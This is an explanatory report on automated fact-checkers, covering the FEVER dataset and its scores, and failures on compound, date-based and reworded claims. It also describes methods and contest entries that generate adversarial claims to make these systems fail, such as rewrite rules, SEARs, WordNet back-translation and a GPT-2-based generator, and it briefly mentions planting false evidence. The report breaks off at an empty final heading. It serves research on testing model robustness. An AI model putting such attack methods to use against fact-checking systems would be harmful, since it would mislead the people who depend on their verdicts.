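# How automated fact-checkers fail on compound claims, dates and changed wording

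## How a claim is checked against Wikipedia

An automated fact-checker is a computer program that takes a claim, usually a single sentence, searches a body of text for relevant passages, and judges the claim against them. Journalists take a long time to do this work by hand, and since about 2014 researchers have tried to automate part of it. The programs handle short, plain claims well, but they do less well when a claim joins several propositions, when its truth depends on dates or the order of events, or when it uses unusual wording or a name that several people share.

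Much of the research on these weaknesses uses the *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification) dataset and others derived from it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims, each with a verdict and, where the verdict requires evidence, the Wikipedia sentences that justify it.

### How the FEVER claims came about

All systems check claims against the same frozen copy of Wikipedia from June 2017. Thorne and colleagues took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages and paid annotators to turn each sentence into short claims about the page's subject. The annotators also saw the opening sentence of every page linked from the source sentence, so they could use facts from a second page. For example, from a sentence listing India's neighbours and the opening sentence of the page on China, an annotator could write that India borders the world's most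 populous country.

The annotators then altered these claims by rephrasing them, negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing the verb or object with something similar or dissimilar. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" might become a claim that he visited France. Some alterations leave a claim true, while others make it false or impossible to check. The claims average between nine and ten words.

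In a separate round, annotators who knew the page but not the source sentence gave each claim one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justify the verdict, called the gold evidence. The dataset contains 93,367 supported claims, 43,107 refuted claims and 48,971 with not enough information. The three verdicts are equally common in the parts that Thorne and colleagues set aside for testing.

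The standard for a refutation is strict. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships, so the correct verdict is "not enough information". The gold evidence is also incomplete, since regular annotators marked only 72% of the evidence that expert annotators found when searching the whole of Wikipedia without a time limit.

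### One claim from search to verdict

*DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with the claim "Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers." A system receives only this sentence. Most systems of the period processed it in three steps.

The systems began by narrowing some 5.4 million Wikipedia pages to a handful. The baseline system of Thorne and colleagues compares the words and word pairs in the claim with those on each page, gives rare words more weight, and keeps the five closest pages. False claims make this harder because the false part is also used in the search. For example, a claim that the producer Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers also brings up pages about the rapper Eminem, whose real name that is. Hidey and Diab (2018), in *Team SWEEPer*, had the same problem with a claim that gave the producer's birthday as 21 February instead of 11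 February. The search also returned pages on people born on the 21st. They trained a classifier to use page titles and the grammatical subject of the claim, among other features. This raised the share of development claims (those used to tune systems) with all the necessary pages in the top five from 55% to 91%.

The system then ranks the sentences on the retrieved pages by how well they match the claim and usually keeps five. For this claim, the opening of the producer's page is enough: "Shane Lee Lindstrom (born February 11, 1994), known professionally as Murda Beatz". The page search and sentence selection together make up the retriever.

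Finally, the verifier, a separate model in most of these systems, takes the claim and the selected sentences and outputs a verdict. The opening sentence does not mention Marshall Mathers. To correctly refute the claim, the verifier has to treat the professional name as a stage name and Lindstrom as the real name, and assume that a person has only one real name.

Training a verifier to recognise insufficient evidence is difficult because claims with that verdict have no gold evidence to learn from. Thorne and colleagues tried substituting either a random Wikipedia sentence or a sentence from the page closest to the claim. With gold sentences supplied for the other claims, random sentences gave 88% correct verdicts and closest-page sentences gave 81%. In the complete system, closest-page sentences gave the better result. A verifier trained on random sentences had mostly been given unrelated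 text labelled "not enough information", and it tended to classify related but uninformative sentences as support or refutation.

### Three scores

Label accuracy is the share of claims that receive the correct verdict, whatever evidence the system returns. Evidence recall is the share of supported and refuted claims for which the returned sentences include a complete set of gold evidence. The FEVER score combines the two by giving a supported or refuted claim a point only if the verdict is correct and the returned sentences include a complete set. A claim whose correct verdict is "not enough information" needs only that verdict to earn the point. The official scoring program, *fever scorer*, counts only the first five returned sentences.

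The table applies these rules to five claims from the FEVER literature. The system's answers are invented.

| Claim | Correct verdict | System's verdict | Complete evidence returned? | Correct label | FEVER point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schindler's List received no awards | Refuted | Refuted | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers | Refuted | Refuted | No, only sentences about Eminem | 1 | 0 |
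| The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county | Supported | Supported | No, one sentence of two | 1 | 0 |
| David Schwimmer finished acting in Friends in 2005 | Refuted | Supported | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Shakira is Canadian | Not enough information | Not enough information | Not required | 1 | 1 |

Label accuracy is 80%, evidence recall is 50% (two of the four claims that need evidence) and the FEVER score is 40%. The Rodney King claim needs two sentences as evidence, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another giving the county's rank by population. A system that finds only one of them gets no credit for evidence.

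The baseline of Thorne and colleagues reached a label accuracy of 50.91% but a FEVER score of only 31.87%. A program that answered "not enough information" to every claim would have had a slightly higher FEVER score, 33.3%, because a third of the test claims have that verdict and require no evidence. A contest with 23 teams followed in July 2018. The winning team reached a FEVER score of 64.21% and a label accuracy of 68.21%, according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues. That team ranked candidate pages partly by their number of readers, which helps when the claims come from popular pages but may not help elsewhere.

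A system can score zero on a claim even though it returned valid evidence, because the annotators missed that evidence. Thorne and colleagues checked 961 of the baseline's failures by hand and found that this had happened in about 22% of them. In 58%, the system had found no correct evidence, so retrieval was still the larger problem.

### Three difficulties that FEVER mostly hides

Hidey and colleagues argue that claims in news articles, speeches and debates are often harder to check than those in FEVER, and they focus on three sources of difficulty.

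A compound claim contains more than one proposition, as in "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author". Her Wikipedia page confirms that she was an author but does not mention New York, so the correct verdict is "not enough information". A verifier given the sentence about her writing may well label the whole claim "supported". Many compound claims are also multi-hop claims, which a system can check only by combining several sentences or pages.

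Claims about time can require a system to compare dates as well as find them. To check that the Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see it become a state", a system has to identify the governor (William Henry Harrison), find the year of statehood (1816) and the year of his death (1841), and compare the two. The verifier can fail at the comparison even when the retriever has found both dates.

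The remaining difficulties are wording and names. The claim "Patrick Stewart is someone who does acting for a living" uses a roundabout phrase for "actor", and Wikipedia has pages on more than one Patrick Stewart. A system can therefore fail to match the phrase to "actor", or match the name to the wrong man.

The rules for writing FEVER claims kept much of this out. Annotators had to put a single piece of information in each claim and name its subject directly, and Thorne and colleagues removed the 6.63% of claims that annotators flagged as vague or ambiguous. Differences of tense did not count, so a sentence saying that Frank Sinatra was a singer supports the claim that he is a musician. Dates mattered only if the claim named a period, as in "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013", which is refuted because he was dead by then.

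Most of the resulting claims are simple. According to Hidey and colleagues, 83.18% of the supported and refuted development claims need only one piece of evidence, and 89% need only one page. An automatic tagger found dates in 17.81% of the development claims and times of day or similar expressions in 0.22%. Checking a claim that contains a date may not require reasoning about time, because the same date may appear in the evidence.

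An average over such claims says little about the harder ones. Hidey and Diab broke down the results of their 2018 system by the number of sentences a claim requires:

| Sentences required | All necessary pages retrieved | All evidence retrieved | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 93% | 86% | 74% |
| Two | 26% | 17% | 65% |
| Three or more | 14% | 3% | 73% |

Most of the loss occurs in the page search, particularly when the evidence is on two pages. When the system had the right pages for a claim that needed two sentences of evidence, it selected about 60% of that evidence. The last column is harder to explain. For claims that needed three or more sentences, the system almost never had the full evidence, yet it gave the correct verdict about as often as on the simplest claims. Few claims are in this group, and part of the evidence may be enough for a good guess, but label accuracy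 alone would not have shown that the evidence was missing.

The FEVER score only partly reflects failures on claims that need evidence from more than one sentence. If such claims make up 17% of the supported and refuted claims in a balanced test set, they are about 11% of the whole set. A system could fail all of them and still score as high as 89%.

### Attacks on claims and attacks on evidence

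Researchers therefore began writing claims to make systems fail. An adversarial claim is one written or altered to cause an error, although its correct verdict is known. The Wikipedia text and the system under test stay the same. For example, one could change the Murda Beatz claim to "Murda Beatz was born Marshall Mathers three years before 1997." The year is right and the name is wrong, so the claim is still refuted, but the system now has to handle two propositions, a subtraction and a different phrase for "real name".

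This differs from planting false evidence. An attacker who edited the producer's page to give his name as Marshall Mathers would corrupt the source and leave the claim unchanged, and a system that then answered "supported" would have read its evidence correctly. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) lists 38 published attacks on claims and 13 on evidence, with a separate group for attacks that produce both together. Defending against planted evidence mostly means protecting and vetting sources, which is outside the scope of this report.

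An adversarial claim is informative only if it is fluent and its stated verdict is correct. Otherwise, what looks like the fact-checker's error may be the claim writer's. Liu and colleagues require this too, so that a failure reflects faulty reasoning rather than sensitivity to noise.

### Language models that write their own searches

In the systems described so far, the retriever finishes before the verifier starts, so the verifier cannot request a missing page. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) contrast this design with newer ones in which a language model controls the search. One of these, FIRE, searches again when its confidence in a verdict is low.

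In *LifeMem* (2026), for example, the instructions for a FEVER agent have the model alternate between written reasoning and one of three actions. It can search for a Wikipedia page by name, which returns the first paragraph, look up a keyword on the last page found, or finish with a verdict. It has at most four steps. The Murda Beatz claim could take two, a search for his name and a verdict. The Rodney King claim could take three, because the page on the riots gives the name of the county to search for next. The 2018 systems lacked this step-by-step process, but a claim with several parts can quickly use up all four steps.

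More searching does not necessarily improve verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model, with nine billion parameters, on 216 FEVER claims using the full Wikipedia copy. With a single search per claim, the model labelled 63.4% of the claims correctly. When it worked as an agent and chose its own searches, it labelled 65.3% correctly, a difference that could be chance, and needed 8.6 model calls per claim instead of about one. The agent passed on a complete set of gold evidence for only 81 of the 144 claims that have one, compared with 108 for the single search. A stronger model might search better, so the result does not show a limit on agents in general.

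Of the 79 claims that the single-search version got wrong, 59 were labelled "not enough information". In an earlier, smaller sample, nearly all errors on claims with this label were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues did not examine whether the retrieved text justified those verdicts. Because the original annotators overlooked so much evidence, some of these errors may be in the labels rather than the verdicts.

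Language models can also give the wrong verdict after reading the evidence correctly. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The model in the Pavlíček study had the sentence that refutes this and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check then found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues found the same kind of contradiction between a model's assessment of the passages and its stated verdict in eight of the ten models they compared.

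## Three ways of generating adversarial claims, compared

In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) compared three methods of turning existing FEVER claims into adversarial ones. They altered only the claim and kept its gold evidence, so they didn't have to search Wikipedia again. When an alteration reversed a claim's meaning, they also reversed its verdict.

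They attacked six systems. Four had led the 2018 contest: NSMN, HexaF, Enhanced ESIM and the Transformer, in that order. The other two were versions of the original FEVER baseline, one using the DA verifier and the other the ESIM verifier. Both verifiers are neural networks that compare the wording of the claim and the evidence.

### Rules written by hand

FEVER's annotators often reused the same constructions. In an earlier version of the study, *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019), Thorne and Vlachos found that "is a", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in" were among the most frequent word pairs in the training claims. A verifier trained on such claims may perform badly when the same facts appear in a different construction. To test this, Thorne and colleagues wrote 61 rules that each recognise a common pattern and move its parts into a new template.

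One of the original claims is "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". According to the evidence, Peter Yates directed the film and D'Antoni produced it, so the claim is refuted. The rules produce three kinds of new claim from it (the last example fills in one of the published templates):

| Kind of rule | Number of rules | New claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite that keeps the meaning | 19 | There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt | Refuted |
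| Simple negation | 19 | Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni | Supported |
| Complex negation, which also rewrites the claim | 23 | There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Phillip D'Antoni | Supported |

The three claims share nearly all their important words with each other and with the evidence, so a verifier that relies on shared words will struggle to tell the true ones from the false one.

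Some rules go wrong because they match sentences their writers did not anticipate. The rule that turns "X is a Y" into "There is a Y called X" changed "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". Rules that negate a claim can also give the new claim the wrong verdict. One template turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born". If the original claim was supported, the new one is refuted, so reversing the verdict works. But if the original was refuted because it gave the wrong birthplace, the new claim is also false, and reversing the verdict would wrongly label it as supported.

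### Replacement rules learned from a model's errors

A program can also find rules by itself. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced such rules, known as SEARs, for models that answer questions or classify the tone of film reviews. The program paraphrases a sentence by translating it into other languages and back, then tests the model on each paraphrase. If the model was right about the original but wrong about a paraphrase, the program turns the difference between the two sentences into a candidate rule.

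For example, a model that answers questions about pictures answered "What color is the tray?" correctly but "Which color is the tray?" incorrectly. From this pair, the program can propose replacing "What" with "Which" everywhere, only before "color", or before any noun. It drops the broadest version because that would also change "What is he doing?" to "Which is he doing?" From the remaining candidates, it selects a small set that causes many errors with little overlap.

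The program judges whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning by dividing the probability that the translation models give the paraphrase by the probability they give to returning the original sentence unchanged. The division is needed because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is spread over all of them and each one gets a low share. The score is sometimes wrong, so Ribeiro and colleagues have people vet the final rules. Their 26 volunteers, who had all taken a graduate course in the field, accepted on average 17.3 of 20 rules for film reviews but only 8.7 of 20 for questions about pictures.

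Thorne and colleagues applied three sets of SEARs to FEVER. They generated one from NSMN's errors on the full development set of 9,999 claims, which took more than two months, and another from a sample of 1,000 claims, which took about a day. The third came from the film-review model, and some of its rules transferred well, such as replacing "movie" with "film", which doesn't change the verdict on the Bullitt claim. But in all three sets, many replacements of "a" with "the" produced nonsense or changed the meaning. Other rules deleted words like "only". For instance, the claim that Peter Yates directed only Bullitt is false, but deleting "only" makes it true, so the old verdict is wrong.

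### Synonyms and back-translation

The remaining method replaces nouns and adjectives in a claim with related words from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. WordNet supplies only base forms, so the result may be ungrammatical. A machine translation model then converts it into another language and back into English to make it more fluent.

Thorne and colleagues ranked the resulting claims by the same kind of probability ratio that SEARs use and discarded the top and bottom quarters. Claims at the bottom had drifted from the original meaning, while some at the top were nonsense full of repeated words. Many bad claims remained, partly because the method takes words from every sense of the original word, so a film director could become a conductor. Translation also replaced some names with pronouns, which breaks FEVER's rule that a claim must name its subject.

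### Potency

If an alteration makes a refuted claim true but the label remains "refuted", a system that correctly answers "supported" is marked wrong. Thorne and colleagues therefore estimated a correct rate for each attack, which is the share of its claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules of the task. They judged about 100 claims per attack by hand and ran the systems on a balanced sample of 1,000.

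Write f(s, a) for the FEVER score of system s on attack a, and c(a) for the attack's correct rate. Then:

Raw potency(a) = average over all systems s of [1 − f(s, a)]

Potency(a) = c(a) × raw potency(a)

On the claims from the hand-written rules, the six systems scored 56.36%, 48.85%, 45.25%, 31.53%, 20.72% and 18.32%. The average is 36.84%, so raw potency is 63.16%. Multiplying by the correct rate of 89.5% gives a potency of 56.53%.

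| Attack | Raw potency | Correct rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| None (unmodified claims) | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs, all development claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| SEARs, sample of 1,000 claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| SEARs, film reviews | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| WordNet and back-translation | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

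WordNet with back-translation caused the most errors but had the lowest potency, because about two thirds of its claims were faulty. Potency can never exceed the correct rate, so even if every system had failed on every claim, this attack's potency would have been only 34%, lower than that of the unmodified claims.

The systems lost 44.79% of the available points on unmodified claims. Potency includes those losses, so its natural starting point is that figure rather than zero. The rules raised raw potency by about 18 points from there.

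Potency also depends on which systems are tested. The published scores imply that the rules would have a potency of 48.8% against the four contest systems alone and 72.0% against the two baselines alone. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) used the same formulas and reported that a version of the rules had a potency of 49.68% against a different group of eight systems and a correct rate of 82.33%. Potency figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Liu and colleagues noted in 2025 that the field still had no common set of models and measures for such tests.

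The small samples matter less. With 100 claims, an estimated correct rate of 34% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which puts the potency of the WordNet attack somewhere between 16% and 28%. Its rank relative to the film-review SEARs is uncertain, but the lead of the hand-written rules is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

A more serious limitation is that the formula multiplies two averages without recording which claims the systems got wrong. In the WordNet attack, 34% of the claims were correct and the systems' average score was also about 34%. The formula gives a potency of 22.32% whether the systems earned nearly all their points on the correct claims, which would mean those claims rarely fooled them, or earned all their points on faulty claims and failed on every correct one.

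Scoring only the correct claims would solve this problem, and Thorne and Vlachos originally defined potency that way before scaling it by the share of accepted claims. But someone then has to check every claim, which Thorne and colleagues considered too expensive for attacks that generate thousands. Later work has automated the check for claims rewritten by language models. When *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted only valid rewrites, the success rate of one attack fell from 78.40% to 0.27%.

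### Resilience and the new ranking

Resilience measures how well a system scores under several attacks, with more weight on the attacks whose claims are more often correct:

Resilience(s) = sum over attacks a of [c(a) × f(s, a)] ÷ sum over attacks a of c(a)

The Transformer scored 56.36% on the rules, 44.24% on WordNet with back-translation, and 58.26%, 62.66% and 68.67% on the three sets of SEARs, in the order of the table above. Multiplying each score by the matching correct rate and adding the results gives 1.707. Dividing that by 2.91, the sum of the correct rates, gives a resilience of 58.66%, the highest of the six systems.

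| System | Place in 2018 contest | FEVER score before the rules | FEVER score after the rules | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 | 73.87% | 56.36% | 58.66% |
| NSMN | 1 | 68.77% | 48.85% | 51.09% |
| HexaF | 2 | 67.37% | 45.25% | 50.06% |
| Enhanced ESIM | 3 | 62.76% | 31.53% | 43.98% |
| Baseline with ESIM | – | 32.83% | 20.72% | 26.86% |
| Baseline with DA | – | 27.73% | 18.32% | 22.28% |

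The weights make little difference. A plain average of the five scores gives the Transformer 58.0% and ranks all six systems in the same order.

The Transformer rose from fourth place to first after the attack, but most of its lead existed beforehand, so the rise is weaker evidence that it is harder to fool than it seems. Before the rules altered the claims, it scored 73.87% on them, five points more than NSMN. These claims came from the original FEVER dataset, not the contest's test set, on which the Transformer had scored only about 57%. Thorne and colleagues describe the effect of the rules on it as marginal, but this is true only if its score after the attack is compared with its contest result. Altering the claims lowered its score on them by 17.51 points, which was still the smallest loss among the four contest systems.

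NSMN was also at a disadvantage because two of the three sets of SEARs came from its own errors. HexaF scored higher than NSMN only on those two attacks.

### Where the systems failed

The hand-written rules mostly reorder a claim and add common words, so the claim keeps its keywords and a search still finds the right pages. Evidence recall fell by only about five to six points in every system except the Transformer. The verifiers' accuracy fell much more. Even when Thorne and colleagues supplied the manually marked evidence to rule out retrieval errors, the accuracy of the DA verifier fell from 82.38% to 62.56% and that of ESIM from 83.58% to 60.66%.

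Negation lowered these verifiers' accuracy the most. In the earlier study, which used 65 rules, DA's accuracy with the evidence supplied fell from about 89% to 76.80% on rewrites that kept the meaning, to 56.97% on simple negations and to 48.85% on complex ones. Thorne and Vlachos suspect that the models rely on word overlap, which hardly changes when "not" is added to a claim. Liu and colleagues report that a later method, CLEVER, improved accuracy on supported and refuted claims from these attacks by about ten points. It works by subtracting the verdict a model would reach if it saw only the claim.

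Two of the contest systems failed in opposite ways. Enhanced ESIM still found complete evidence for 80.93% of the altered claims that need it, but it labelled most altered claims "supported", and its FEVER score halved. The Transformer tended to answer "not enough information". *Team Papelo* (Malon, 2019) explains that the Transformer tests candidate sentences one at a time with a classifier built for high precision. On unfamiliar wording, the classifier accepted fewer sentences, and evidence recall fell from 71.47% to 50.00%.

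In a balanced sample, this habit pays, because a third of the claims earn their point for that verdict alone. Negated claims offer no such points, because Thorne and Vlachos negated only supported and refuted claims. Their FEVER scores after each kind of alteration show the difference:

| System | Meaning kept | Simple negation | Complex negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.21% | 40.37% | 28.81% |
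| HexaF | 50.25% | 47.84% | 41.86% |
| NSMN | 48.21% | 49.16% | 40.67% |
| Enhanced ESIM | 35.40% | 50.58% | 46.45% |

Of the four systems, the Transformer is the best when a rewrite keeps the claim's meaning and the worst on both kinds of negation. The reverse is true of Enhanced ESIM. The Transformer also came first in the balanced sample that Thorne and Vlachos used to rank the systems, in which about 60% of the claims were rewrites that kept the meaning.

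## The FEVER 2.0 contest of 2019

The hand-written rules, SEARs and WordNet replacements all alter claims mechanically. In 2019 the FEVER organisers also invited other researchers to write harder claims. Thorne and colleagues ran the contest in three phases. First some teams built fact-checkers, then others tried to make them fail, and finally the builders could repair their systems.

### Building, breaking and repairing

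Eight systems took part. Four were the leaders of the 2018 contest, listed here by team name: UNC (the NSMN system), UCLMR (HexaF), Athene (Enhanced ESIM) and Papelo (the Transformer). The fifth was the original FEVER baseline. The other three, DOMLIN, GPLSI and a system from Columbia University, were new.

The organisers hosted all eight systems on a website. An attacking team could submit a sample of 50 claims twice a day and see every system's FEVER score on it. This let teams test their attacks before submitting a final entry of up to 1,000 new claims, split equally among the three verdicts. The organisers checked every claim by hand, gave half of them to the builders to help them fix their systems, and kept the other half for a blind test.

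Three outside teams submitted valid attacks, and the organisers added a version of their own hand-written rules.

| Attack | Claims in blind test | Raw potency | Correct rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab (Samsung) | 79 | 78.80% | 84.81% | 66.83% |
| Columbia | 501 | 68.51% | 81.44% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg (University of Massachusetts Amherst) | 102 | 79.66% | 64.71% | 51.54% |
| Organisers' rules | 498 | 60.34% | 82.33% | 49.68% |

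The Papelo team also entered an attack, but it did not count because all its claims had the verdict "not enough information", which broke the rule on balance. The attack's published potency of 64.79% and correct rate of 91% imply that the systems averaged only about 29% on these claims, while a program that always answered "not enough information" would have scored 100%.

Only Columbia submitted a repaired system, so the contest provides a single case of how well builders can respond to such attacks.

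### Claims that leave out the search terms

*FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg* (Kim and Allan, 2019) describes the Amherst team's two aims. Some claims leave out the words that would lead a search to the evidence. Others are meant to make a system stop at a sentence that seems to settle the matter when the next sentence withdraws or qualifies it. The team submitted 203 claims: 100 from a template, 73 adversarial claims written by hand, and 30 ordinary claims with the verdict "not enough information" to balance the set.

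| Type | Example | Difficulty | Accepted in blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityLess | No university has more than five alumni who became US presidents | The evidence is on Harvard's page, but the claim does not name Harvard | 2 of 5 |
| EntityLinking | Kanha Tiger Reserve has many swamp deer | The main evidence calls the animal a barasingha | 3 of 5 |
| SubsetNum | Nerva, Spain, is larger than Madhya Pradesh | One of the areas needed is on a page the claim does not name | 36 of 47 |
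| Controversy | The September Dossier revealed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme | One sentence reports the allegation and the next calls it false | 4 of 7 |
| NotClear | Arnold Droz-Farny proved the Droz-Farny line theorem in 1899 | The page says it is unclear whether he had a proof | 3 of 20 |
| FiniteSet | Nobody has been executed in the Republic of Ireland since 1960 | A system has to infer this from a sentence about the last execution | 1 of 5 |

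SubsetNum uses a simple inference: if A is part of B, and B is smaller than C, then A is smaller than C. Nerva is a town in the Spanish province of Huelva, which covers 10,148 square kilometres. The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh covers 308,252, so the claim that Nerva is larger is false. A search for the words in the claim can find the pages on Nerva and Madhya Pradesh, but the area of Huelva is on a third page, which a system has to identify from the page on Nerva. Kim and Allan also tried a version about population, which compared Indonesia with a town in Iraq.

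The organisers' annotators rejected more than a third of the team's claims. The hedged statements did worst, with the annotators disagreeing with the label on 17 of the 20. Kim and Allan had labelled these "not enough information" because Wikipedia calls the matter unclear. They could not tell whether the annotators had treated the hedged sentence itself as evidence or had found other evidence. The label on the published FiniteSet example is also doubtful. Kim and Allan mark the claim about Ireland as refuted, but their evidence, that the last execution was in 1954, supports it.

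SubsetNum accounts for 36 of the 49 accepted adversarial claims. Thorne and colleagues broke down the scores only for types with more than five accepted claims, which left out the other five types in the table. The contest therefore provides a good deal of evidence about one template and almost none about claims without searchable names or claims that a later sentence contradicts.

A small trial during development gives some idea of the other types. Kim and Allan ran five claims on seven of the hosted systems, including "More than 10 people have walked on the moon". Of the 35 verdicts, 14 were correct, but only one, UNC's on a claim that Borneo is larger than Crete, came with the expected evidence. The old baseline, the weakest system in the contest, got four of the five verdicts right. Kim and Allan warn that four of the five claims have many possible sources of evidence, so the systems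 may have returned valid sentences that the team had not listed.

### Claims from a language model

The winning attack came from Samsung's research institute in Poland and is described in *TMLab* (Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka, 2019). It used a modified version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 continues a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its user has little control over what comes next. The researchers added a second input, a list of target words for the next sentence, and called the result the Generative Enhanced Model (GEM).

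GEM trained on random sentences from Wikipedia. For each one, it received the preceding sentences and 20% to 60% of the sentence's words as target words, and had to produce the sentence and the text after it. The target words sometimes included a few unrelated ones so that the model would learn to leave some out. GEM predicted 53% of the tokens correctly, compared with 43% for a GPT-2 trained on the same text without target words.

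The team wanted claims that no single sentence could settle, so they built each one from two linked pages:

1. Pick a random Wikipedia page and a second page that its opening sentences link to.
2. Mix sentences from both pages to form the context, leaving out the second sentence of the linked page.
3. Draw the target words from that missing sentence.
4. Add the title of the first page to the end of the context, so that GEM continues with a statement about its subject.

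For example, Remmina is a program for controlling another computer remotely, and its page links to the one on Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol. GEM used these two pages to produce a claim that Remmina is a client for Windows but must run on a Linux system. The claim contains terms from both pages but contradicts itself. Filters then removed very short or long outputs, near copies of the first page's opening sentence, and any output with a number or date missing from the first page.

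People still had to supply the verdicts and evidence. Two linguists labelled each claim independently and agreed on only 58.5%. In the final labels, 72.6% of the generated claims were refuted, 13.7% lacked enough information, 4.3% were supported and the rest contained language errors. A model that blends facts from two pages mostly produces false statements, which made it hard to meet the contest's requirement for balance.

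The team therefore wrote supported claims by hand, using double negatives, comparisons of distance or size, words with several meanings, and paraphrases that borrow phrases from unrelated Wikipedia articles. One paraphrase states that finding a theory of everything "still remains a challenge". Of the 155 claims the team submitted, GEM generated 104 and people wrote 51. So people wrote most of the supported claims and GEM generated most of the refuted ones, and a difference in difficulty between the two verdicts could be due to how the claims were produced.

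The hand-written claims also contributed more to the victory than their number suggests. The eight systems' average FEVER score on all 79 blind-test claims was 21.20%, or 134 of a possible 632 points. On the 44 generated claims that the annotators accepted, the average was 38.07%, which is also 134 points, out of 352. The published figures therefore imply that no system earned a point on the other 35 claims, which were either hand-written or rejected. The systems did about as well on the 44 accepted generated claims as on claims made with the organisers' simple rules, where they averaged 39.66%.

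### Correct verdicts without the evidence

Two types of claim brought every system's FEVER score to zero, although the systems gave some correct verdicts:

| Type | Accepted claims | Average label accuracy | Average FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab's paraphrases | 9 | 43.06% | 0% |
| SubsetNum | 38 | 16.12% | 0% |

Across the eight systems, these percentages correspond to 31 correct verdicts out of 72 on the paraphrases and 49 out of 304 on SubsetNum. None of these 80 correct verdicts came with a complete set of gold evidence. Claims of both types need evidence, so the systems either guessed or relied on partial or unlisted evidence.

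For SubsetNum, the likely cause is the missing third page. Kim and Allan had predicted that systems would fail to find it and answer "not enough information". The low label accuracy fits that prediction, since every SubsetNum claim is either supported or refuted, and guessing at random between those two verdicts would be right half the time. The verifiers may also be poor at comparing areas, but the contest could not test this because the verifiers rarely, if ever, had all the figures to compare.

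The results on the paraphrases are harder to interpret. The team wrote its manual claims to offset a shortage of supported ones, so "supported" was probably the correct verdict for all nine. A system biased towards that verdict would often be right without interpreting the claim correctly. Thorne and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar wording kept the systems from identifying the right evidence. They did not report evidence recall for these claims, so it is unclear whether the page search or the sentence selection failed.

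Some of the zeros may also come from incomplete gold evidence. Thorne and colleagues reported that after the 2018 contest, volunteers examined what the systems had returned for 618 claims and found 308 additional valid sets of evidence. They mention no such check in their report on the 2019 contest. There were only nine paraphrases, so a few omissions could greatly affect the results. SubsetNum is less vulnerable because fewer alternative sets of evidence could settle its comparisons.

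The survey by Liu and colleagues attributes one of the zero scores to the attack that mixes facts with GPT-2, but the organisers' breakdown assigns it to the hand-written paraphrases. On GEM's claims, nearly all correct verdicts earned a point, probably because many were "not enough information" and needed no evidence.

### The ranking of the systems

Resilience weights each of the four attacks by its correct rate, regardless of how many claims it contains, so TMLab's 79 claims made up about 27% of the total weight and Columbia's 501 about 26%.

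| System | FEVER score on the original test | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| UCLMR | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% |
| Columbia | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| Baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

On average, the systems scored 58% on ordinary claims and 29% on adversarial ones. A program that answered "not enough information" every time would have scored about 33% on resilience, if each attack was balanced as the rules required. Five of the eight systems scored lower than that, though Columbia's was only slightly lower.

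DOMLIN had the best FEVER score. Stammbach and Neumann (2019), in *Team DOMLIN*, designed it to find evidence on a second page. Given the claim that Ryan Gosling has been to a country in Africa, it can find a sentence about his trip to Chad, follow the link to the page on Chad, and choose a sentence there that takes the first one into account. DOMLIN used Athene's page search, but its resilience was about ten points higher than Athene's, so the gain came from the later steps. GPLSI kept Athene's page search and verifier and changed only the sentence selection. It scored 3.5 points lower than Athene on the original test and almost six points lower in resilience.

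Papelo had the second-lowest FEVER score but the highest resilience. Its 1.5-point lead in resilience could easily be chance, since two of the four attacks had about 100 claims or fewer and the margin of error on each resilience figure is roughly three to four points. Its high resilience is still surprising, because it trailed DOMLIN by 11 points on ordinary claims. It had also been the most resilient of six systems against the organisers' earlier attacks.

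### Why Papelo did well

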